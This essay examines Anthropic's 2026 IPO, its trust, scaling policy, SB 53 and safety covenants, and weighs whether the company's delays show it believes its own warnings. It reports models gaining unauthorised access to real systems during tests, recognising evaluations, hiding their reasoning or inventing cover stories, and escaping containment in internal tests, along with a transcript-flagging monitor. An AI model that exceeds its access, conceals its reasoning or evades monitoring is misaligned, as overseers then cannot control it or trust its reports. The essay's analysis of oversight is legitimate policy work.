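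Anthropic did make the trust easier to scrutinise by filing the trust agreement with the S-1. Before that, the agreement was private, so on 7 October loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, could only guess how shareholders might dissolve the trust. The agreement lets outside shareholders sue to enforce its terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the case. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that everyone else must rely on the trustees, the company or the Founder LLC to enforce it. A 10% stake would cost tens of billions of dollars, and nobody who first invested in the November sale could qualify before November 2027.

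### The safety rules Anthropic wrote for itself

Anthropic once had something close to the board trigger that Schuler wants. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical commentary, traces how Anthropic dropped that commitment. In October 2024, the company replaced some of the policy's numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones. SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, responded by lowering Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and lowered it again to 1.7 a year later. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the commitment to pause with regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and goals that Anthropic called ambitious but nonbinding. The company raised $30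 billion from investors that same month.

Anthropic could make these changes because it wrote the policy. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, proposed amendments. The board approved them after consulting the trust, but did not need the trust's consent. Schuler's argument is most convincing here, because Anthropic removed its most important safety commitment without needing permission from anyone outside the company.

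The present policy still places some limits on the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risks other developers already create, the board and the trust must both approve the report, according to Sharma. This gives the trust a veto over the argument that outsiders have most reason to doubt, because every company in a race can make it.

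The policy may soon be tested if, as Anthropic warned in November, AI is about to speed up progress enough to trigger extra rules. But the company itself made the estimates behind that warning, and it can still rewrite the rules.

Anthropic is equally noncommittal in the prospectus. It says only that it may slow or stop development if the risks exceed the available safeguards, according to البيان's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026), an Arabic news report. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down on its own, because it thinks the other measures it supports would be useless unless the whole industry adopted them.

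### Penalties in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it, with penalties if they don't. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Covered causes include AI help with biological weapons, serious crimes a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control.

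A developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, failing to report serious incidents, or making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. The law also protects employees responsible for assessing catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities.

If Anthropic publishes a rule in its framework that it will test every new model for a certain danger, and then skips the test, the attorney general can take it to court. That makes the rule an enforceable commitment, so it would be an exaggeration to say that nothing binds the company.

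SB 53 has two large gaps, though. The developer writes its own framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic also published a framework to comply with the law that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it described as voluntary, so breaking a rule that appears only in the policy would not necessarily break the law.

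The penalty is also tiny for a company of this size. At the rate Anthropic was earning money between July and September, it took in $1 million about every eight minutes. A public finding that it had broken its own safety rules would hurt its reputation far more than the fine. (The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines.)

### A missed revenue target

Sharma, who works on international AI standards, proposed a practical test in Fortune two days after the filing. He imagines a chief executive who has promised a new model to customers and reserved the computers to run it. The safety team wants more time, and the finance chief sees a shortfall in the quarter's revenue. Sharma asks who can insist on a delay, and whether that decision would stand if the chief executive objected.

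His test has three parts: the authority to pause, the money to sustain the pause, and consequences for anyone who ignores it. Anthropic does only moderately well on authority. Before each release, a specialist team checks the model for abilities that could help hackers, and the company may then delay, restrict or withhold it. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee this. But Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on a release.

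Anthropic does much better on its ability to pay for a delay. Sharma suggests that finance chiefs calculate what a 90-day delay would cost. According to Mowshowitz, the company had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, and its third-quarter revenue and adjusted operating margin imply costs of about $15 billion for the quarter. At that rate, it could have covered its costs for more than two years with no revenue, and it could still sell its existing models while a new one was delayed. Anthropic then raised about $79 billion before fees by selling 956 million shares at $83 each, and about $12 billion more from the extra shares that the underwriters bought.

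A pause will become harder to afford as Anthropic's committed payments for computing power fall due. Some of its financing also depends on growth. Rijo notes that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If a cautious delay caused Anthropic to miss a target, it could lose access to some of that money.

The published rules specify few consequences for breaking them. Sharma wants the company to name the person responsible for any override and record the reasons before it releases the model. He also wants clear penalties for unauthorised overrides. The board could dismiss a chief executive who ignored a required approval, but no published rule obliges it to.

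Anthropic therefore appears able to afford a pause and has people who could order one, but outsiders cannot be confident that those people would prevail over a determined chief executive. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

### The comptroller's letter

Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, tried to use the share sale to hold Anthropic to its caution. He oversees pension funds for teachers, police officers, firefighters and other city workers. On 14 October he wrote to Dario Amodei asking him to pause the IPO. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, which summarises his account to CNBC, he wanted Anthropic first to respond fully and openly to concerns about safety, governance and development that the company itself had raised.

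Levine pointed out that Amodei had called on the whole industry to slow down. According to 东方财富网's *纽约市审计长要求Anthropic推迟IPO 直到AI风险得到更好控制* (2026), he argued that the same caution should apply to the timing of the share sale. He also worried that a catastrophic safety failure after the listing could badly damage the share price.

Levine had little bargaining power. The funds held $330 billion in assets at the end of August, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026), but the city's stake in Anthropic was worth less than $10 million, all of it held through private markets. If Levine declined to buy more, plenty of other investors would take his place.

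Anthropic did open talks with the New York comptroller, as La República's *Anthropic inicia conversaciones con el Contralor de Nueva York* (2026) reports. The day after the letter, it announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get employee-level access to assess risks. Amodei had already proposed outside evaluators in September, so the letter probably did not prompt the announcement. The access gives METR no power to stop anything, though it could help outsiders find out whether Anthropic follows its own rules.

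Levine repeated his warning in early November, and the sale went ahead later that month. البيان notes that New York's pension funds might become long-term shareholders after the listing. If they bought 24,100 shares directly at the offer price, they could sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit, though they would face the same lenient test as anyone else. The sale Levine wanted to delay could therefore give him a new legal right and a financial reason to hesitate before using it.

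### What a safety covenant could look like

Lenders routinely use covenants. A company might promise its bank to keep its debts below a certain level, and the bank can demand its money back if the company breaks the promise. Anthropic also accepts binding terms from its investors, including Google's revenue conditions. A safety covenant would apply the same idea to the dangers described in the prospectus.

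For example, Anthropic could sign an agreement with California's attorney general not to release a more powerful model until an outside evaluator had examined it for 60 days and published a report. If the evaluator found that the model could do most AI research without human help, the board would have to halt the release until specified safeguards were in place. If Anthropic released it anyway, it would forfeit $10 billion held in escrow, and the Founder LLC would lose its special vote for a year. Changing the agreement would require the trust's approval and a year's notice. These terms would meet all three of Schuler's conditions.

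The penalty has to be large because breaking the covenant could be very profitable. If an early release were worth $4 billion to Anthropic, and the company thought it had a 50% chance of being caught, it would gain on average by breaking the covenant unless the penalty were at least $8 billion. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. For people who already have billions, losing control of the company might be a stronger deterrent than any fine.

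OpenAI has already agreed to something similar. When it restructured in October 2025, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that gives the safety committee of its controlling nonprofit explicit authority to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker notes that under OpenAI's internal safety framework, Altman or a designated alternative still makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, warned that many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the commercial board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

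The attorney general had leverage because OpenAI began as a charity, and the state supervises charitable assets. Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, so it would have to volunteer for a similar agreement, or legislators would have to require one.

One serious difficulty with a covenant of this type is defining a breach. "Do not build anything dangerously powerful" is too vague for a court, and a test score may be a poor measure of danger. Models can also recognise when they are being tested, as Anthropic admits. A covenant would work better if it mostly covered actions that are easy to verify, such as giving the evaluator access, publishing the report and waiting 60 days. Anthropic could do all of these and still release a dangerous model, but only after an outside examination.

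Investors would also make poor enforcers. They might prefer to overlook a breach because a pause could cost them money, and any fine the company paid would reduce the value of their own shares. Some companies have agreed to pay investors if they miss a public goal. In 2024 the Italian power company Enel had to pay higher interest on some of its bonds because it missed a target for reducing emissions, so its bondholders earned more because it polluted more than planned. A public official or an independent trustee would have better reasons to enforce a safety covenant.

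The hardest problem is that a covenant would not bind Anthropic's rivals, so a pause by Anthropic alone might only leave the field to less careful companies. One solution would be a covenant that took effect only when the other leading developers signed similar ones. Anthropic says it wants the whole industry to slow down together, so it could offer to sign such an agreement without giving up much. Proposed federal rules would have a similar effect if they bound everyone.

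Special guardians of a company's mission also have a poor record. Fortune (2026) reports on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School about companies that gave such guardians the power to override investors. The only three are the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune calls the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's a spectacular failure, and OpenAI had a crisis in 2023. Three cases are too few to predict what will happen at Anthropic, but they are a good reason to decide in advance who would have the final say in a dispute.

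A covenant could still be useful despite these objections. Outsiders would learn more about Anthropic's intentions from even a modest one than from a longer risk section.

### A warning is not a promise

Schuler is right that Anthropic's warnings commit it to very little, but that does not make them meaningless. A warning is meant to inform people of a danger, and it can be true or false even if it includes no promise about what the company will do.

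If a landlord told tenants that the boiler might explode but did not promise to repair it, they would be right to be furious about the boiler. But the warning would still be true and useful, because it would give them the chance to move out or call an inspector.

Levine asked Anthropic to delay the sale, citing the company's own concerns, though nothing it had said obliged it to do so. Investors can use the warnings to decide against buying the shares, and legislators can quote them in support of a stricter law. People cannot move away from a danger to all of humanity, so those who take the warning seriously have more need of someone to inspect the company.

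## Whether the company acts as if it believes the warnings

Little compels Anthropic to be cautious, so its voluntary actions are evidence of whether it believes the warnings. If the law forced every developer to delay risky models, a delay would show only that Anthropic obeyed the law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that the company has often made sacrifices nobody required: "we have given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead". Outsiders can check part of that claim against what the company did in 2026.

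### How conduct can be evidence

Economists call an act a costly signal of a belief if someone who did not hold the belief would lose a lot by doing it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic's leaders believe in the danger. Leaders who believed in it would almost certainly put a warning in the prospectus, say 95% of the time. But lawyers would usually persuade leaders who did not believe in it to include one too, say 80% of the time. The warning should therefore raise the observer's estimate only from 50% to 54%.

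Suppose that 40% of companies that believe their own warnings would delay a valuable model for safety, and only 10% of companies that don't believe them would. A delay should then raise the estimated probability that the company believes its warnings from 50% to 80%. If there is no delay, the estimate should fall only to 40%, because most believers wouldn't have delayed either. These percentages are invented, but they show why a few expensive decisions can be stronger evidence than many statements.

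If the company made a decision expecting to lose by it, the decision is evidence that it believes the warnings, even if it unexpectedly turns out to be profitable. A penalty that nobody foresaw is not evidence of belief. A decision is also evidence only about the danger it addresses. For example, a bank that installs better locks is probably worried about burglars, but it may or may not be worried about earthquakes.

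Building powerful AI is only weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders disbelieve the warnings. Newport thinks sincere believers would stop, but people who fear AI might keep building it if they distrust their rivals even more. Such people should still put a lot of their resources into safety and slow down when they can, so whether Anthropic does these things is a fairer test.

### Holding back Claude Mythos

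Anthropic's best-known act of restraint before the filing was refusing in April to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It gave up about two months of general sales of its strongest model before releasing a version with guardrails in June. How much revenue it lost is unclear, and the publicity may have made up for some of it, since investors and customers learned that Anthropic had a model too powerful to sell.

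Even if the decision to withhold the model was expensive, it was about hacking. A company that did not believe AI could cause extinction might still not want customers using its product to break into banks. Withholding a model from the public also does not reduce the risks of using it inside the company. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that misaligned models were more likely to cause a catastrophe through its own use than through customers' use.

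The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding models back has drawbacks and can backfire, because a sudden jump in what the public can use may catch society unprepared. The Mythos decision is decent evidence that Anthropic worries about cyberattacks, but it does little to show whether the company believes the sentence about extinction.

### The incidents and the evaluators

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported another from its own testing of a Claude model. Anthropic paused some tests afterwards. The pause was a small sacrifice, and almost any company would have done the same on legal advice.

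Anthropic's explanation of the July incidents was more revealing. The models had reached the internet because an outside contractor's test environment was misconfigured, so Anthropic could have put most of the blame there. But *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on 31 August, admits to a failure of operational security and to two problems with the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Publishing this while preparing to sell shares was awkward, though less so than it looks, because Anthropic had described both problems before.

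In September the company retracted part of its account of the incidents. This could mean that the first version was careless or too kind to Anthropic, or that the company was willing to correct itself in public a few weeks before its filing. Either way, the retraction is a reason to trust Anthropic's descriptions of its own failures less and outsiders' findings more.

The main outsider is METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic planned an independent METR review of the incidents and later invited its researchers to examine internal data and interview staff. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. The finding was embarrassing for a chief executive who had just asked the industry to slow down, although investors may have welcomed it. *Anthropic delays the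 training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) cites the finding in its coverage of the company's latest decision.

A company that privately thought its models were harmless would see little risk in letting evaluators in, because it would expect them to find nothing. METR's access is therefore better evidence that Anthropic is not hiding much than that it is afraid of what it is building.

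### Quarrels with the government

Anthropic's principles hurt it most visibly in its dispute with the Pentagon. The company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk.

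Nolan reports that a federal district court ruled in August that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against it. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. The company warns investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might put off buying its products or insist on extra protections in their contracts.

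Anthropic must have expected to lose some government business by refusing, even if it didn't foresee the whole punishment. But someone can object to mass surveillance without ever having worried about extinction. The company didn't avoid military work either. Tangermann (2026) writes in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* that the Pentagon relied heavily on Claude during its war on Iran. Still, the dispute shows that Anthropic's leaders will lose money over one principle, which makes it easier to believe that they would do so over another.

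The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is weaker evidence. The agency, which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic did not choose to be investigated and would have to pay for lawyers whatever it believed. The inquiry is relevant mainly because it gives the company more to lose by being candid. Anthropic warned in the S-1 that its positions on safety could bring political backlash, so it knew that speaking openly about danger might attract officials' attention.

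### Where the computing power goes

The most damaging number for Anthropic comes from its own *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports that 6% of research computing power went to safety work in a sample week in July. Research driven by AI used 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

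Anthropic's defence is that safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026; roughly, "Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development"). That is reasonable up to a point, since a team can do valuable work by studying small models or reading transcripts.

But in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong. If so, Anthropic's safety researchers could presumably use more computing power. Money was not the obstacle either. The company already had enough cash to cover more than two years of costs, and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that it raised another $26 billion from a private sale of shares on top of the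 IPO. Yet in the September draft of the prospectus, according to 凤凰网, the company wrote that it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety.

The same set of measurements shows that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in February and about 26% by August, with people setting the direction and supervising. IT之家 also reports that, as part of this supervision, software flags about 100,000 transcripts of the models' work each week and passes the 50 or so most urgent, about one in 2,000, to human reviewers.

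This matters because Anthropic has identified AI that speeds up its own development as one of the main dangers, and Mowshowitz considers it the core of the company's business plan. A company that believed the warnings might still automate its research, hoping to use the faster progress to make AI safe. But it should then want safety work to grow at least as fast as the automation, and one sample week is not enough to tell whether it has. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the figures, since no rule required it to and critics were bound to quote them.

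Anthropic's commercial plans are at odds with its essays. In mid-September, days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that the company was considering launching a model to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Releasing a finished model is different from training a stronger one, however, and Amodei had not proposed halting either. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic called steady releases indispensable to staying at the frontier.

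In that September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to only one unilateral step, admitting outside evaluators. Limits on the pace of development would need the whole industry to take part, and he wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown on those terms would be no evidence that Anthropic believes its warnings, because the company would lose nothing relative to its rivals. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was suspicious of the timing because Amodei was calling for a slowdown while he was ahead and about to sell shares.

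In February, Anthropic gave a similar reason for abandoning its promise to pause. According to Futurism, it argued that if one developer stopped while others went on, that developer's safety research would fall behind the models that mattered. Someone who feared AI could sincerely believe this argument, but someone looking for an excuse to continue could also use it. The argument is therefore poor evidence of whether Anthropic believes its warnings, including where Mowshowitz found it in the S-1.

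### Staff, founders and the company

Asking whether "Anthropic" believes the warnings treats three different authors as one. Hubinger and Marks spoke for themselves when they said in September, under their own names, that AI might kill everyone. They had something to lose, because they worked for a company about to go public.

More staff have spoken since the filing, though anonymously. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. She had more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal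 tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for it.

These accounts are good evidence that alarm inside the companies is real, but a poor guide to how common it is, because Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees and the most worried have the most reason to call a reporter. Anonymity also makes speaking less risky. Still, it is hard to see how leaks about a company's inability to control its best products would help to sell its shares, which had been trading for less than a week.

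The same employees give a reason to doubt their bosses. Mills found that staff feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a wider break with former allies. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". They may be right, but their complaint is about Anthropic's judgement more than its honesty, since people can sincerely believe the warnings and still be dangerous.

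Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, worked on AI risks as early as 2016, five years before the company existed. In September he wrote that within six to twelve months, a group of AI agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Could" leaves him some room, but he will look foolish if AI agents are nowhere near that capable by September 2027. Anthropic took a smaller risk with its reputation in the prospectus, because the warning there has no date.

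Anthropic is the legal author of the S-1, but it has no beliefs apart from those of the people who run it. Lawyers draft its statements for particular purposes, and those statements can seem inconsistent. In the *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that expected harm from known misalignment was low and that its models were very unlikely to be severely misaligned in some hidden, pervasive way. Two months later, it warned investors about existential risk. Both can be true, since the report assessed particular models and the warning in the S-1 is about "sufficiently advanced" ones.

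### The delay after the listing

In October, Schuler had written about whether Anthropic would delay a model at visible cost. An early test came on 30 November, eleven days after trading began, when Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

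He also described other delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not good enough. It had also limited staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. That restriction is more relevant to the extinction warning than the Mythos decision was, because it covers the company's internal use of a model.

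| Delay in 2026 | Length | Stated reason or background | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos | About two months | Fear of cyberattacks | Lost sales |
| OpenAI: training pause in August | Two weeks, reportedly | A summer of security incidents | Lost research time |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Higher standards for alignment and security | Part of its lead, and later revenue |
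| Anthropic: general release of newer models | Until its filters improve | Filters below its own standard | Postponed sales |
| Anthropic: using a new model to build the next | 14 days, as a trial | Risk of runaway self-improvement | Slower research |

Anthropic's pretraining delay is at least three times as long as OpenAI's reported pause. By Amodei's account, the delay was a precaution, whereas a company that pauses after a scare may only be trying to avoid another one. But OpenAI's pause shows that a developer without Anthropic's reputation for caution can also stop for a while.

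Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would give up half its lead. The immediate financial cost is much smaller, because the models already on sale are unaffected, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. If the next model would have increased revenue by 10%, the delay would cost Anthropic roughly $0.8 billion at the rate it was earning in the third quarter, and shareholders would not see the loss for months.

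Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 that day, adding about $190 billion to the company's value. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (roughly, "Anthropic jumps 16% despite slowing AI development"), reports the view that the safety measures had increased trust in the company. If investors reliably rewarded caution, delays would cost the company little and so would reveal little about whether it believes its warnings.

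The jump has better explanations, though. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributes much of it to reports that Anthropic was about to announce a discovery about encryption. Cybersecurity shares rose sharply the same day, with Cloudflare up 11.9%. Anthropic's shares had also fallen into the $70s the week before and recovered to about $92 before the announcement, so bargain hunters were probably still buying. A spokesperson had mentioned the delay to Mills six days earlier, adding that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", so it was not entirely new either. By 3 December the shares had reached $123.18, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

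Anthropic has delayed a model, but the delay has had no visible cost so far. The decision is still some evidence that the company believes its warnings, because Amodei could not have known that the shares would rise. It would be stronger evidence if he had clearly made it under pressure from public shareholders, but he wrote only that the company had decided "recently", which could mean before the listing.

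Some readers suspected that the delay was not real. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another, RogerDearnaley, thought the delay was genuine but said that safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about as long that autumn. If he is right, the delay may have barely changed Anthropic's position relative to its main rival.

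The movement of staff is harder to dismiss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. That is only about 2% of its employees, but they come from the teams that build its models, where they are hard to spare. The evaluators now working inside the company, who include METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, could also check whether the pretraining run has stopped.

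The delay goes further than Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1 suggested, since Anthropic slowed down without waiting for anyone else. Mowshowitz (2026) remained unconvinced, writing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by pressures that outsiders cannot easily see.

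The 14-day waiting period supports his mixed verdict. Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. That is at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic is trying out by choice. He also still rejects a general pause, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

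Amodei has said he will extend the pretraining delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress by January. An extension would be stronger evidence than the original delay that the company believes its warnings, because Anthropic would have to tell its new shareholders that it was postponing a date it had given them, possibly while its rivals were training stronger models.

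## Why the judgment was left to investors

Amodei and his board will decide in January whether to extend the delay, but Anthropic addressed its formal warning to potential buyers of its shares. Two commentators in Singapore, 白士泮 and 石建政 (2026), quoted the warning with its conditions intact in their Lianhe Zaobao article *Anthropic上市——人类安全与科技争霸的博弈* (roughly, "Anthropic's listing: human safety against the contest for technological supremacy"). They noted that people online had reduced it to a company admitting that its product might end humanity. Then they asked why investors ended up judging a matter that bears on human survival.

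Investors received the warning because they were the only people the law required Anthropic to warn in this way, not because anyone had chosen them for their ability to judge such risks. In 1933 Congress decided that federal officials should make companies tell the truth about their shares rather than decide which shares were fit to sell. Congress has not yet given any agency the separate job of deciding whether an AI company may train a dangerous model.

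### Telling buyers or protecting them

凤凰网 published an essay by the historian Jill Lepore (2026) in Chinese as *Anthropic上市与天堂的货币化* (roughly, "Anthropic's listing and the monetisation of paradise"). The essay compares the S-1 with an appeal to investors from 1833, in which John Adolphus Etzler, a German engineer living in the United States, promised to show within ten years how to create a paradise. Machines driven by the sun, wind and sea would supply everything people needed, without labour. Etzler proposed shares of $20 each, and no securities law obliged him to explain what might go wrong.

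American states began to regulate such offers in the early twentieth century. Under a Kansas law of 1911, the state's bank commissioner could stop a company from selling shares if its plan was unfair to investors or if, in his judgment, the company did "not promise a fair return". Letting a regulator refuse an offering it judges unfair or unsound is called merit regulation. By 1933 nearly every state had a law against dishonest share sales, but promoters could often avoid these laws by selling by mail from another state.

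An early draft of the Securities Act of 1933, written after the crash of 1929, would have let officials cancel a registration if they thought the business unsound. Congress left that power out and chose disclosure-based regulation, in which the regulator checks that a company states its risks, not whether the investment is sound or the business safe. President Roosevelt told Congress that the government should do nothing that people might take as a guarantee of new shares. He wanted to add a second rule, "let the seller also beware", to the old one that the buyer must beware. Lepore ends her summary of Anthropic's risks with only the rule about the buyer.

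William O. Douglas, who later chaired the SEC, thought the new law would not do enough for ordinary buyers. In 1934 he complained that the people most in need of guidance would get little comfort from balance sheets and contracts, because they lacked the training to use them or were too intent on a quick profit to care. The same complaint could apply to a 335-page prospectus. The usual defence is that professional investors read these documents and their trading moves the price, so everyone else gets a fair price without reading anything. This holds only if the professionals can estimate how much the risk should affect the price.

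Some states went on judging merit for decades. In December 1980, Massachusetts officials barred residents from buying shares in Apple's IPO because they thought the shares were too risky. Apple eventually became the most valuable company in the world, and opponents of merit regulation have told the story ever since. It is only one case, remembered because of how it ended, and the same kind of review also kept out many swindles. But it shows how easily an official can mistake an unfamiliar business for a bad one.

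In 1996 Congress took this power away from the states for shares listed on the main national exchanges, including Nasdaq. States can still prosecute fraud, but none could have refused Anthropic's offering as unsound. China has also moved toward relying on disclosure. Its securities regulator used to decide which companies could list. Chen and Zhao, in *The comprehensive implementation of the registration-based system of IPO regulation in China*, describe how a new board of the Shanghai exchange began testing a registration-based system in 2019 and China extended it to the whole stock market in February 2023.

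### What the SEC's review covers

In June, Anthropic wrote that it could choose to go public after the SEC "completes its review". The SEC's staff review the filing, not the company. They compare it with the disclosure rules and with what the company has said elsewhere, and send written comments. If Anthropic had called its safeguards effective, the staff could have asked what it based that on. If it had described a break-in as a possibility after one had happened, they could have asked it to say that the break-in had happened. They would not have tested Claude or visited the data centres, and they had no power to ask for a safer model.

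When the SEC declares the registration statement effective, the company can complete its sales. The SEC does not certify the document or the shares by doing so, as noted on the cover of the S-1. It can issue a stop order if it finds a materially false or incomplete statement, but not because a fully described business plan is dangerous.

A registration statement takes effect automatically 20 days after filing unless the company asks for a delay, as most do, to give the SEC's staff time to comment. When the company is ready, it asks the SEC to choose an earlier date. The Act requires the SEC to consider "the public interest and the protection of investors" when it decides. That phrase might seem to have allowed the SEC to refuse Anthropic's request on the ground that extinction is against the public interest.

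The SEC probably could not have held up the offering for long. By custom and under its own rules, it has used its power to hold up offerings mainly to enforce disclosure and fair dealing in the sale. Anthropic could also have dropped its request for a delay and waited 20 days for the filing to take effect automatically. A few companies went public that way during the federal shutdown of autumn 2025, when most of the SEC's staff were away. To block such a sale, the SEC would have needed to find something misleading in the filing.

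David Sacks and Senator Elizabeth Warren both wanted more than this, for different reasons. After Coxon resigned, according to Direct Message News, Sacks said the IPO "must be paused" until someone had investigated the claims. The demand was odd because Sacks accuses Anthropic of trying to bring on heavy regulation, yet he was asking officials to hold up a lawful sale over a safety complaint. Warren wrote to Amodei after the filing, calling for "greater scrutiny" of the risks before they spread into the public markets. She was worried about pensions and the financial system, which are at least subjects the SEC deals with.

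The letters between Anthropic and the SEC's staff should become public soon, though probably no earlier than mid-December, because the SEC normally waits at least 20 business days after a filing takes effect to release them. They may show whether the staff asked about the sentence on extinction, and whether the SEC or Anthropic wanted the models' misbehaviour at the top of the list of risks.

### Whether a securities regulator should judge AI

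The simplest defence of leaving the judgment to investors is that the SEC would be bad at making it. Its staff are mostly lawyers, accountants and economists. Even Anthropic, which employs some of the world's leading specialists in AI safety, admits that its ability to measure alignment may decline, and the SEC is unlikely to do better by reading the company's account of its tests.

Merit regulation wouldn't have settled the question raised in Lianhe Zaobao, because its purpose was fairness to buyers. State reviewers looked at whether the price was too high, whether insiders had bought their shares too cheaply, how much the underwriters charged and whether new shareholders got a fair vote. They might well have objected to the Founder LLC's 50.1%. But they would have approved a company that sold fairly priced shares with equal votes, even if it used the money to build something that could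 kill everyone.

Refusing the sale would also have been an indirect way of making AI safer. Anthropic already had enough cash to keep training models for a long time, and without the sale it would have owed the public less information. It published its figures for computing power, the account of the stolen password and the trust agreement because it wanted to list. Such disclosures can benefit people who will never own a share. *Anthropic's IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears* (Lim, 2026) reports analysts' view that they could bring more scrutiny from regulators while demonstrating transparency.

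The argument has limits, because the proceeds will pay for a great deal of computing power, and a long enough delay to the sale would have slowed Anthropic somewhat. But a rule about training would slow the training of dangerous models more directly than delaying the sale, and it would also cover companies that never sell shares to the public.

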